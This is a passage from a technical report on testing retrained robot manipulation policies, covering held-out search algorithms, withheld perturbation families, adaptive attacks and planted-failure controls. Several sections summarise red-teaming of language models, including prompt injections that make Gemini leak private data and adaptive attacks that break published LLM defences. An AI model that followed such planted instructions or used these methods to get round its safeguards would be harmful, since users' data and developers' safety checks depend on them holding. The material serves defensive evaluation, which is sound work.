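Fewer runs may be enough to compare searches when each run gives a detailed score, such as how much of a program it reached. A robot search often shows only whether it found a failure, so comparing these searches takes more runs.

### Comparing the two policies statistically

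A team needs a statistical test to claim that failures are harder to find than before retraining, but not to show that the retrained policy can fail. One mug that the gripper is confirmed to drop more than half the time disproves the claim that the search finds no such mug.

For yes-or-no results, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both policies were equally easy to break. If the search finds a failure in all five runs on the base policy and in two of five on the retrained one, that probability is 17%, despite the large apparent improvement. With ten runs on each policy and the same proportions, it falls to 1%.

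The number of rollouts before the first failure is more informative than whether a run found one. The Mann-Whitney test ranks the runs on both policies by this number and checks whether those on one policy tend to rank later. Runs that find no failure tie for last. Schloegel and colleagues point out that with three runs per group, this test can never reach the usual 5% threshold. There are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so even if every run on one policy ranks ahead of every run on the other, the two-sided probability is 10%. They recommend permutation or bootstrap tests instead, but a permutation test has the same limit with three runs per group. With five per group, the same complete separation has a probability of 0.8%.

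The team should also report the size of the difference. In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), a guided search beat random search on three versions of a vision model, with a probability below 0.1% each time. But its lead in search quality was 26% on one version and 100% on another. Both fuzzing reviews suggest a measure called Â₁₂, which for the two policies is

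$$\hat{A}_{12} = \Pr[X > Y] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[X = Y]$$

X is the number of rollouts a run needs to break the retrained policy, and Y is the number needed to break the base policy. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and 1 means the retrained policy always took more rollouts to break.

If the team compares the policies with four different algorithms and tests each comparison at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 19% when the tests are independent. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 1.25% here.

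### A minimum for small and large budgets

With a small budget, the gripper team should use a random sample and one held-out algorithm that moves through the space differently from the training search. Its original search worked outward from the standard mug in small steps, so a quality-diversity search over whole handle shapes would be a good choice. The team tests each policy on 2,000 random mugs, then runs the held-out algorithm on it with five seeds and 2,000 rollouts per seed. Testing both policies takes 24,000 rollouts, or about 11 hours at the speed Kim reports, although a large VLA would probably take longer. Five runs are enough to find most failures that a single run finds 30% of the time, but with so few runs the team can confirm only large differences between the policies.

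With a large budget, the team should use 10,000 random mugs per policy and two held-out algorithms that differ in at least their objective and starting points. With ten seeds each, this comes to 100,000 rollouts, or about two days at the same speed. If disturbances can change during an attempt, as pushes do, one of the algorithms should be a learned adversary. The team should give each of its runs at least as much training as the original adversary had, which will usually take far more than 2,000 rollouts.

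If even 24,000 rollouts are too many, shortening the runs is better than using fewer seeds, as long as the shorter search still finds failures in the base policy.

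## Withholding whole families of perturbations

A search with a new algorithm or seed still covers only the families of perturbations someone chose for it, so a search over handle shapes can't reveal that the gripper drops wet mugs. To test how the policy handles a kind of perturbation it wasn't trained on, the team has to keep a whole family out of training, and so must first decide how to divide perturbations into families.

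### Where one family ends

In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) classify a change as visual if the first camera image looks different, semantic if the written instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move the robot differently. A change can be more than one of these, which gives seven categories that they divide into 22 narrower axes. For example, a thicker mug handle is both visual and behavioural, while a heavier mug that looks the same is only behavioural.

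The taxonomy puts friction and mass on the same axis, because both can change without changing the image, but the gripper team's plan lists wet surfaces and mug weight as two families. A policy that practises with heavy mugs may learn to grip harder, which would also help with wet ones, so withholding wet mugs while training on heavy ones is a weaker test than it seems. Pushes are not among the 22 axes, and Gao and colleagues say that others may need to add new axes.

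It is harder to decide whether lighting and background colour belong to the same family. Gao and colleagues put lighting and surface colour on separate visual axes. Among extensions of the LIBERO benchmark, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats lighting, background and texture as one family, while *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates lighting from background.

Changes in lighting and background may well be the same thing to a policy that sees through cameras. Fei and colleagues tested ten VLAs, and the models that coped with new lighting were mostly the ones that coped with new backgrounds. Scores on the two had a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.29 between lighting and the robot's starting pose. These figures are rough because several of the ten are versions of one model. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real robot, with an average correlation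 of 0.84 between visual axes and 0.02 between axes from different categories, although their main comparison covered only three models.

But whether lighting and background are different problems can depend on the policy's cameras. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses a wrist camera and a fixed camera, but Fei and colleagues also trained a version without the wrist camera. On long tasks, this version succeeded 46.0% of the time under changed lighting, compared with 89.4% for the normal version. It did slightly better than the normal version with changed backgrounds, so lighting and background are clearly different problems for it. The researchers think the wrist camera's close-up view changes little with the light.

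Correlations show only that the same models do well on both families. To find out whether training on one also fixes the other, researchers have to train on one and test on the other. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Predictive Red Teaming*, where they retrained a real robot arm's policy on about 100 demonstrations in each of three conditions: blue light, a blue table background and a different table height. Success also rose two- to fivefold under lights and backgrounds of other colours, so a new colour is probably not a new family. Because they trained on light and background together, we can't tell whether training on just one would have improved both.

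The gripper team can test whether lighting and background belong in one family for its own policy. Before the plan is final, someone on the sealed side retrains a spare copy of the base policy on lighting failures only, then searches it for background failures. If most of the background failures have disappeared, the two belong in one family. If the result is unclear, merging them and withholding both is safer.

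### Three designs and their costs

The totals below assume six families and, as before, five searches of 2,000 rollouts for each policy and family. They include the same searches on the base policy.

| Design | Policies to retrain | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out each family in turn | 6 | 120,000 |
| Withhold one family for good | 1 | 20,000 |
| Withhold combinations, searching every pair | 1 | 300,000 |
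| Withhold combinations, searching all families together | 1 | 20,000 |

In the first design, the team retrains six copies of the base policy, each on five of the six families, and searches each copy in the family left out of its training. This design best shows how the training method copes with unfamiliar changes. However, none of the six copies is the policy the team will want to release. That policy would normally be trained on all six families, which leaves no unfamiliar family to test it on.

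Permanently withholding one family of perturbations from training lets the team test the policy it will actually use, but that policy never trains on the withheld family. If wet mugs are common in kitchens, a clean test does not justify leaving them out of training.

Fei and colleagues ended up with something like this design when they retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations that covered six of their seven families but not the robot's starting pose. With a changed camera position, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, which removed 84% of the failures. With a changed starting pose, it rose from 21.7% to 30.3%, which removed 11%, the smallest share of any family. The camera result looks slightly better than it should, because the camera angles in training were only 5 degrees away from those in the test. Still, a reader who saw only the overall rise of 11.6 points would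 not have guessed how little success improved for the withheld family.

The same experiment shows why a family should be withheld completely or not at all. The layout family included both extra objects on the table and new positions for the target object, but the training data covered only the extra objects. Success on the whole family rose by 8.9 points, but readers can't tell from this number whether the policy got any better at finding a target that had moved.

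### Combinations

The third design withholds only combinations. The policy may train on every family, but only on one at a time, and the test combines them. The team has to check the training logs to confirm that the policy hasn't already trained on the combinations, because many simulators vary lighting, friction and position together by default.

Many robot tests change one thing at a time. Gao and colleagues limit their taxonomy to single changes, and *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same in a benchmark with separate variants for the target's appearance, its location, the background and the instruction. Testing changes separately makes it easy to see what caused a failure, but it can miss failures that occur only when two things change together.

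Shi and colleagues found this with the walking controller from the DARPA competition, before they retrained it. They kept the tight limits on orientation errors and foot pushes from their main attack, and limited speed commands to 0.5 metres per second and turning commands to 0.5 radians per second. They trained an adversary for every combination of these three perturbations.

| What the adversary could change | Did the robot fall? |
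|---|---|
| Commands only | No |
| Orientation readings only | No |
| Pushes on the feet only | No |
| Any two of these | Yes, for all three pairs |
| All three | Yes |

With this controller, the robot falls when a small error in the orientation readings coincides with a small push. Withholding any one of the three families (commands, pushes or orientation errors) and searching it alone would have missed this failure. For example, if a team had trained the controller on commands and pushes, a search over orientation errors alone would have found nothing, and the controller would have passed.

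Combinations can also be worse than expected when each change is harmful by itself. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each of six changes and each of the 15 pairs. If two changes acted independently, the success rate with both should be at least the product of the two separate rates. The policy succeeded in 85.75% of attempts with a new background and 57.30% with a new camera position, so we would expect at least 49% with both, but it succeeded in 37.7%. The success rates for all 15 pairs were below the product, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant.

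Searching every pair takes many rollouts, and with six families there are also 42 larger combinations. A single search that can change all the families at once is a sensible alternative. It has a larger space to explore, but Shi and colleagues' adversary still succeeded when it controlled all three kinds of disturbance. When such a search finds a failure, the team can find which changes the failure depends on by returning one family at a time to normal and repeating the attempt. At 20 rollouts per family, this takes 120 rollouts.

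For the gripper, the best plan is probably to withhold one family permanently and run one sealed search over all the others together. This takes 40,000 rollouts. The withheld family should be one the robot will meet only occasionally, so that the lack of practice does little harm.

A fixed benchmark can give a first impression with little effort. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a LIBERO-PRO test with four families of perturbations, four groups of tasks and 200 attempts for each combination of family and group, or 3,200 rollouts. However, a fixed benchmark does not search for the worst cases, and anyone who trains a policy can download LIBERO-PRO, so the team can't assume that its families are new to the policy.

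### Scoring against a policy trained on the withheld family

Suppose the retrained policy lifts only 30% of very wet mugs. That could be a serious weakness, or it could be close to the best any policy could do with the gripper's fingers. Researchers working on image classifiers solved the same problem in 2019 by comparing each model with one trained directly on the withheld type of change.

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) sets out the method in three steps. The tester first chooses distortions that differ from those used in training, such as artificial fog or warping. The next step is to apply them at a wide range of sizes, because a narrow range can reverse the conclusion. Finally, the tester compares the model's accuracy with that of models trained against the same distortion. The accompanying paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), turns this into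 a score called UAR:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the accuracy of model M under attack A at distortion size ε. ATA is the best accuracy at that size among models trained against A. A score near 100 means that M is about as accurate under A as the best models trained against it.

The researchers chose the six distortion sizes by looking at the directly trained models. The range runs from about the largest distortion that hardly affects these models to the point where their accuracy drops below 25% or people can no longer recognise the image.

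Kang and colleagues trained classifiers against an attack that changes each pixel by a limited amount. When they raised the limit in training from 4 to 16 brightness levels, the score against that attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average over six unfamiliar attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. A team that tested only with the training attack would have chosen the model that did worse on average against the unfamiliar ones. Later research took up the idea of testing against unfamiliar attacks, but according to *Position* (2024), most of it still dealt with changes too small for people to see, whereas many of the changes that trouble robots are obvious.

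The method applies to robots if we replace accuracy with the success rate in the worst situation the search finds. For example, the gripper team could withhold wet mugs and test three levels of wetness.

| Policy | Damp | Wet | Very wet | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 85% | 50% | 15% | 150 | 62.5 |
| Retrained on other families | 90% | 60% | 30% | 180 | 75 |
| Trained directly on wet mugs | 95% | 85% | 60% | 240 | 100 |

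The directly trained policy lifts 60% of very wet mugs, so the task is possible and the 30% is a real weakness. Retraining on the other families closed a third of the gap between the base policy and the directly trained one.

The comparison is reliable only if the directly trained policy has been trained well. If poor training left that policy's total at 120, the retrained policy would score 150 without being any better. The team should therefore report the success rates along with the score. Someone on the sealed side also has to do this extra training, because trainers who saw the failures used in it would know which family is being withheld.

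### Withholding stronger attacks and larger changes

A recent test of language models withheld material at several levels. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page, email or file for the model to read. A model called GPT-Red wrote the attacks used in training.

For the test, the researchers withheld one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the entire domain of agentic coding, where a model works on software with access to files and tools. They also ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. During training, GPT-5.6's rate of resisting attacks rose above 50% on all the withheld sets and reached 89% on one.

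A robot team could copy this layered design to see how far the improvement reaches. The withheld coding domain corresponds to a new task for the robot, such as pouring instead of lifting, and the withheld datasets are closer to new families. But robots differ in three ways. A language model can in principle ignore any planted instruction, while no policy can succeed in some physical situations, so a robot's results need the comparison with a directly trained policy. Robot rollouts are also slower, so a ranking of failures will usually rest on only a few attempts each, and some failures will land in the "stronger half" by chance unless the team measures them again. Finally, a stored attack on a robot may be a sequence of pushes timed to the old policy's steps, which can miss because the new policy walks differently, so the team should run a fresh search in each withheld family instead of relying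 on stored attacks. Even for GPT-5.6, the strong attacks came from the same attacker as the training attacks, so the test held out attack strength but not the attack algorithm.

For a robot, the simplest equivalent of a stronger attack is a larger change. Shi and colleagues' adversary could not make the walking robot fall when they scaled its orientation errors down to 2 degrees, but it succeeded at 3 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot. Zhou and colleagues moved objects from their usual positions and found that two VLAs failed every time beyond about 0.2 simulator units, while a third, π0.5, did so only beyond about 0.4. A test at 0.3 would have distinguished π0.5 from the other two, but at 0.5 all three would have failed.

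The team can train up to one limit and reserve larger changes for the test, much as Shi and colleagues widened the orientation limit in their second attack. In the wet-mug example, it would train on damp and wet mugs and test on very wet ones. This is a useful addition, but passing shows only that a policy can handle larger changes of a kind it was trained on. The limits should also be in physical units. LIBERO-Plus sorts its cases into five difficulty levels by how many of four VLAs solved them, so a case at the hardest level may involve a small change.

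### Choosing families and reading the result

A withheld family should consist of perturbations the robot could plausibly meet. Shi and colleagues left out joint sensor errors because modern joint sensors are almost exact, but included orientation errors, which they measured at up to nearly 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. An obscure family may be easy to keep secret from the trainers, but failures in it would not be a reason to change the policy.

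Some policies pass a test because they ignore the input that it changes. The VLAs in Fei and colleagues' tests often coped well with reworded instructions. But when the researchers deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the robot usually went for the original object. Anyone who withholds reworded instructions from retraining should also test a few instructions that change what the robot has to do.

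A good result in one withheld family is weak evidence of a good result in the others. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changing the object layout reduced the policy's success rate by 21.3 points, to 67.3%, while moving the camera reduced it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%. Gains can also differ between families. The method in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) beat an earlier model by 10.8 points under sensor noise but by only 0.3 points when the robot started in a different pose.

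If six withheld families were a random sample of everything that could change in a kitchen, a policy that passed in all six could still fail in up to 39% of all families, at 95% confidence. After a pass in only one family, that limit would be 95%. But the sample isn't random, because the team can withhold only the families it thought of and knew how to simulate.

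## Standards for adaptive attacks, and how to show that a search was strong enough

When a held-out search finds no failures, either the policy has none within the bounds or the search was too weak to find them. Researchers who test image classifiers have had to tell these cases apart for years and have often got it wrong.

### Image classifiers that seemed robust

A defence is a change to an image classifier or its training that is meant to stop small alterations to an image from fooling it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. Seven made the classifier's gradients useless, so attacks that follow gradients failed even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. The researchers designed attacks that got around this, and broke six of the seven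 completely and one partly. The other two defences trained the classifier on attacks, much as robot developers retrain a policy on failures. One of these classifiers still got 47% of images right under attack.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the model and its defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist based on experience with broken defences. According to the checklist, testers should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, attack the whole system, and not rely on the attack used in training.

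Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they attacked thirteen recent defences, they broke every one. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Others had optimised a score that didn't reliably correspond to a wrong answer, so their attacks could have missed failures even with a perfect optimiser. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

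In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to make good testing depend less on the tester's skill. Their AutoAttack runs four different attacks with fixed settings. They applied it to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they measured a lower accuracy than the papers had reported. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench, a public ranking of over 120 defences, therefore lists both each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its accuracy under attack.

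A robot team could similarly run a fixed set of searches on every version of the policy, which makes versions comparable, and add a search designed for the version it wants to release.

### The same mistake with language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences meant to stop language models from giving harmful answers or obeying instructions an attacker has planted. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. But attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

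The researchers also ran a competition in which over 500 people attacked the defended models. On a selected subset of the scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Using that search alone would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses that people found.

Some of the developers had trained their models on known attacks. Against one of these models, 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark succeeded, but 96% of those from a new search did. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed list of attacks doesn't generalise. In their view, only training that keeps searching for new attacks as the model changes has produced real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack in that search. Retraining a gripper once on forty mugs is training on a fixed list, whereas the repeated rounds in *RoboCoEvo* are closer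 to training with a continuing search.

Google DeepMind's work on its Gemini models is the closest parallel to retraining a robot policy. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched for planted instructions that made the model send a user's private data to an attacker, and they used such attacks to train Gemini 2.5. They then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. This was stricter than a replay test, because the prompts involved software tools that were not in the training data.

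The researchers then ran three search algorithms from scratch against Gemini 2.5. They used two scenarios, one with an email tool that had appeared in the model's training and one with a calendar tool that they had withheld from training. The table shows how often the best attack from each search succeeded.

| Search algorithm | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
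|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

With the calendar tool, TAP and Beam Search were almost equally good at attacking the old model, Gemini 2.0. Against the new model, TAP still succeeded almost every time and Beam Search never did. A team that had only Beam Search would have concluded that training had solved the problem, and Beam Search's success against Gemini 2.0 would have seemed to confirm that the search was strong. A search that works on the base policy may therefore be too weak to test the retrained one.

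Adapting an attack doesn't always improve it. In an earlier experiment, Shi, Lin and colleagues tried three attacks on each of eight defences, with and without adaptation. The adapted attack did at least as well in 16 of the 24 cases. In the other eight, attacks developed on the undefended model worked better, perhaps because the defended model gave the search a poor signal. This is a good reason for a robot team to keep the arm of the fresh search that starts from the old failures.

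Even the 94.6% may understate the weakness, because the researchers used the same three algorithms to create the training attacks. They acknowledge that they don't know how well the model would resist other kinds of attack.

### The rules for a retrained robot policy

Most of the rules in this table come from Carlini and colleagues' checklist. The rule about choosing a score also draws on Tramèr and colleagues.

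| Rule for classifiers | Form for a retrained policy | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the attacker knows how the defence works | Testers read the training settings, logs and list of failures | Simulators vary many things by default, so the logs may not show everything the policy practised |
| Don't rely on the attack used in training | Hold out an algorithm or a family | Many robot searches learn only from the outcomes of rollouts, so they may share blind spots |
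| Attack the whole system | Include filters, sensor processing and safety stops | Some of these may run only on the real robot |
| Maximise a score that matches real errors | Reward the search for drops and falls, not for a low training reward | The outcome is often clear only at the end of a rollout |
| Try attacks with and without gradients | Use searches that explore in different ways | Contact between objects often makes gradients useless |
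| Allow for random outcomes | Run each situation several times | Every repeat takes a rollout, and a real robot never repeats one exactly |
| Continue until more steps stop helping | Plot the results against the number of rollouts | Rollouts are slow |
| For each image, count the most successful attack | For each situation, keep the lowest success rate from any search | Searches propose different situations, so the team has to compare them on common ones |

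Contact is a problem for gradient attacks because forces change abruptly when objects touch. If a finger misses a handle by a millimetre, making the handle slightly thinner doesn't change the force on it, so the gradient is zero. With image classifiers, gradient attacks are usually the strongest, and testers use gradient-free attacks to check whether something is blocking the gradients. A robot team usually has only gradient-free searches, so it needs other evidence that they work.

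The budgets also differ greatly. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks on common image datasets usually need 100 to 1,000 steps, and gradient-free attacks can need over 100,000 queries to the classifier. Each query takes a fraction of a second. The gripper team's five searches share only 10,000 rollouts.

Carlini and colleagues recommend a test for whether randomness is causing an attack to miss failures. The tester first fixes every random choice and confirms that the attack succeeds, then restores the randomness gradually and checks that the attack succeeds less often. For the gripper, the first step would be to fix the sensor noise and the arm's starting position. If the search can't find a known failure with those fixed, the fault is probably in the search.

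These tests are expensive, partly because they need skilled labour. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack, but this is becoming less true. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code. Current models would probably do better.

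In a fast simulator, a search designed for the retrained policy can use as many rollouts as any other held-out search. That would be impractical on a real arm, where the team should only confirm failures already found in simulation.

### Aiming at what the retraining left out

The most important rule for testing a retrained policy is that the testers know how the developers retrained it and look for what that training missed. The testers may read the training records, but the developers don't see the test plan.

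The Gemini results suggest that this works. Before training, TAP succeeded almost equally often with both tools. Afterwards, it succeeded far more often with the calendar tool, which the researchers had left out of training, than with the other tool.

For a robot, the gap may be in how the developers chose their training cases. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, had to leave out environments in which the policy failed all four attempts. A tester who knows this would start the search from those environments. The task may be impossible in some of them, so the tester should first check that another policy, or a person controlling the arm remotely, can do it.

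The gap can also be in timing. Shi and colleagues trained a walking policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. A learned adversary with the same force limit still made the robot fall. They suggest that random pushes rarely add up to a dangerous sequence. A tester who had read the training settings would have noticed that the policy had practised with pushes this large but not with pushes timed to its steps.

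Knowing about the gripper's training is useful even though most robots never face a malicious opponent, because testers have only a few thousand rollouts and this knowledge helps them choose ones where failures are likely. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs one time in a billion. The gripper team's 2,000 random rollouts would have a 0.2% chance of revealing one that occurs once in a million lifts. If 1,000 grippers each lift 1,000 mugs a day, that failure happens about once a day.

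The objection is partly right about the bounds. If nobody is trying to harm the robot, the search should exclude changes that only an attacker would make, such as a printed pattern designed to confuse the camera. It should still include unlikely combinations of ordinary conditions, because a large fleet will eventually meet them.

Adaptive testing can never prove that a policy is robust, because someone can always think of one more attack. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a test that finds no successful attack has only failed to prove that the defence is broken. But a team can make the smaller claim that a search with a specified budget and specified knowledge of the training found no failures. *RATION* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may access, gives a recent example. The attackers received a description of the system, and two of the attacks could make up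 to 200 attempts at each task.

The robot team has to set this limit before retraining, although it can't yet know what the retraining will leave out. It can fix the number of rollouts and seeds, and the time for designing the search, perhaps two working days. After retraining, the testers read the records and write down their targets before running the first rollout. They should then run the same search on the base policy. *RATION* optimised its attacks only against its own system, and it notes that its results for the other systems in the comparison may therefore understate how vulnerable those are.

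An aimed search should supplement the fully sealed one rather than replace it, because testers who have studied the old failures may be slow to think of unrelated problems.

### Checks on a search that finds nothing

The quickest check is to remove the limits on the perturbations, because every policy must fail if the changes are large enough. The gripper team can make the handle wider than the fingers can open, and a team testing a walking robot can raise the push from 100 newtons to 10,000. If the search still finds no failures, it isn't working. The simulator may be limiting every handle to 20 millimetres without reporting it. If an arm that should rely on its cameras still succeeds in complete darkness, it may be getting the object's position directly from the simulator.

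The limits can then come down in steps, with a new search at each one. Widening the limits should never make the worst case better, because the larger set of situations X′ contains all of the smaller set X:

$$\min_{x \in X'} J(\pi, x) \le \min_{x \in X} J(\pi, x) \quad \text{if } X \subseteq X'$$

This holds for the true minimum but not necessarily for the one a search finds. If the search finds a mug with a 40% success rate when handles may be up to 20 millimetres thick, but nothing below 70% when they may be up to 25 millimetres thick, it has missed at least one failure in the larger set. A difference of a few points could be due to chance, so the team should retest the policy on both mugs before concluding that the search missed a failure.

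A search with a larger budget should also never find less. Within one run this is automatic, provided the program keeps the worst situation found so far. Separate runs can break the rule, especially with a learned adversary, which can get worse as it trains. The team should compare complete runs with different budgets instead of stopping a long run halfway, because some searches adjust to their total budget. Croce and Hein found that one of the attacks in AutoAttack, when given a larger budget, explored for longer and improved more slowly at first but reached a better result in the end. Halfway through a run of 4,000 rollouts, such a search may have found less than a full run of 2,000.

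Random sampling should not beat the guided search when both have the same number of rollouts. If it does, the guidance is leading the search away from failures. This happens with published methods too. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) replicated a study in which a learned search had tested driving software better than random testing, but did not confirm the advantage. The researchers then redesigned the learned search to suit the problem, and it did beat random testing. Testers should also find out why the guided search missed any failure that the random sample found, even if the guided search found more overall.

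The next check is whether the search has stopped making progress. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and confirming that the attack does no better. If a search has found no failures, a plot of failures against rollouts is flat from the start, so it can't show whether the search is still making progress. The team should instead plot a graded score, such as how far the robot tilted in its worst rollout. Suppose the largest tilt is 12 degrees after 500 rollouts, 17 after 1,000 and 23 after 2,000. The robot hasn't fallen, but the search has found a larger tilt each time the budget doubled, so it needs more rollouts.

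The curve can also level off because the search is stuck. Croce and Hein found that the most popular attack on image classifiers stopped improving after a few steps, well short of the best result. Comparing runs from different random seeds helps detect this. If five runs level off at tilts of 19, 22, 24, 31 and 35 degrees, most of them have stopped improving too early. If all five end near 35 degrees, they have probably reached the limit of what this search can do.

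These checks can expose a broken search, but passing them doesn't show that a search is good. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs for classifiers, including several of those above, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Some researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence with none of the signs as robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the absence of these signs doesn't show robustness. A team also needs direct evidence that its search can find the kind of weakness it is looking for.

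### A positive control with a weak side

A positive control gives evidence that a search was strong enough. The team runs the search on a policy with a known weakness and counts how often the search finds it. The base policy can serve as a simple control, but success on it may not carry over to the retrained policy. In tests with the calendar tool, for example, Beam Search worked on Gemini 2.0 but found nothing on Gemini 2.5. A better control is a policy that has a known weakness but otherwise resembles the retrained policy.

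For a walking robot, for example, the team repeats the retraining with the same network, settings and number of rollouts, but with all sideways pushes coming from the left. The resulting control policy should be weak against pushes from the right. Shi and colleagues limited pushes to one side in this way in a small experiment.

Someone who won't run the search then checks for the weakness with steady pushes. If the robot withstands 100 newtons from the left but falls at 60 newtons from the right, the weakness is real and lies within the 100-newton bound. If the robot withstands both pushes, there is no weakness for the search to find, and the team needs a different control. This could happen if training also includes a mirror image of every movement, as it does in some programs for walking robots.

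The testers run the search on the control with the same settings and budget they use on the retrained policy. They may push from any direction and don't know which side is weak. If most runs find a push from the right that makes the robot fall, the search can find a weakness of this size.

A whole missing side is a large gap, so the team should also make controls with smaller gaps. Suppose the team runs the search ten times on each of three controls. The last column is calculated as if the share of successful runs were the true chance of success.

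| Push directions missing from training | Runs that find the weakness | Chance that five runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 180 degrees | 9 of 10 | 0.001% |
| 60 degrees | 6 of 10 | 1% |
| 20 degrees | 1 of 10 | 59% |

If five runs on the retrained policy then find nothing, the policy probably has no gap as wide as 180 degrees, but it could easily have one of 20 degrees. The middle row is uncertain because six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 26%. At that rate, five runs would all miss the gap 22% of the time. The team could run the search more times on the 60-degree control to estimate the rate more precisely.

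Each control requires another round of training, which may be too expensive for a large VLA. In that case, the team can plant a failure in the retrained policy itself.

### Planting a failure

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) presents a planted-failure test for attacks on image classifiers. The test changes only the network's last layer, so the attack runs against almost the same classifier as before.

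The tester starts with one image x₀ and makes many altered copies. Some copies lie well inside the perturbation bound ε, and the rest lie exactly on it. The tester then trains a new last layer g to label the inner copies 0 and the outer copies 1. If f* stands for all the earlier layers, the new classifier is

$$h(x) = g(f^{*}(x)), \qquad h(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for sampled copies with } d(x, x_0) < \xi\varepsilon \\ 1 & \text{for sampled copies with } d(x, x_0) = \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

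Here d is the size of the change to the image, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the gap between the two groups. If the new layer labels every copy correctly, each outer copy is a planted failure within the bound. The tester runs the original attack from x₀ and checks whether it finds an image labelled 1. An attack passes if it succeeds for at least 95% of the starting images.

The test can be too easy, so the tester also tries about as many random changes as the attack tried. If random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, passing is weak evidence that the attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds nearly every time, then checking that the attack still succeeds far more often than random changes. If the attack doesn't succeed nearly every time on any version, it has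 failed the test.

The researchers applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences that had all turned out to be weaker than reported. Eleven evaluations failed. For one defence, the original attack found the planted failure only 4% of the time, and the researchers discovered that part of the network kept changing during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted failure every time. The revised attack also reduced the defended classifier's accuracy from 60% to 1% or less.

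Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the test was too easy, because random changes succeeded over 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but the evaluation wrongly used it to change whatever label the classifier had given, which sometimes corrected a label that was already wrong.

A robot policy has no labels to swap, and its failures happen through physics. The gripper team can plant a failure by adding a small program between the policy and the fingers. The program reduces the grip force F for mugs that resemble a secret mug x₀:

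$$F'(x) = F \cdot \left(1 - c \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d(x, x_0)}{r}\right)\right)$$

Here d is the distance between the two mugs' handle features, r is the distance at which the grip starts to weaken, and c sets how weak it gets. Mugs close to x₀ fall, mugs a little further away slip without falling, and the rest behave as usual. A search that measures slipping can follow this gradual change, but if the grip failed suddenly for a few mugs and worked perfectly for all others, even a good search could find those few only by luck.

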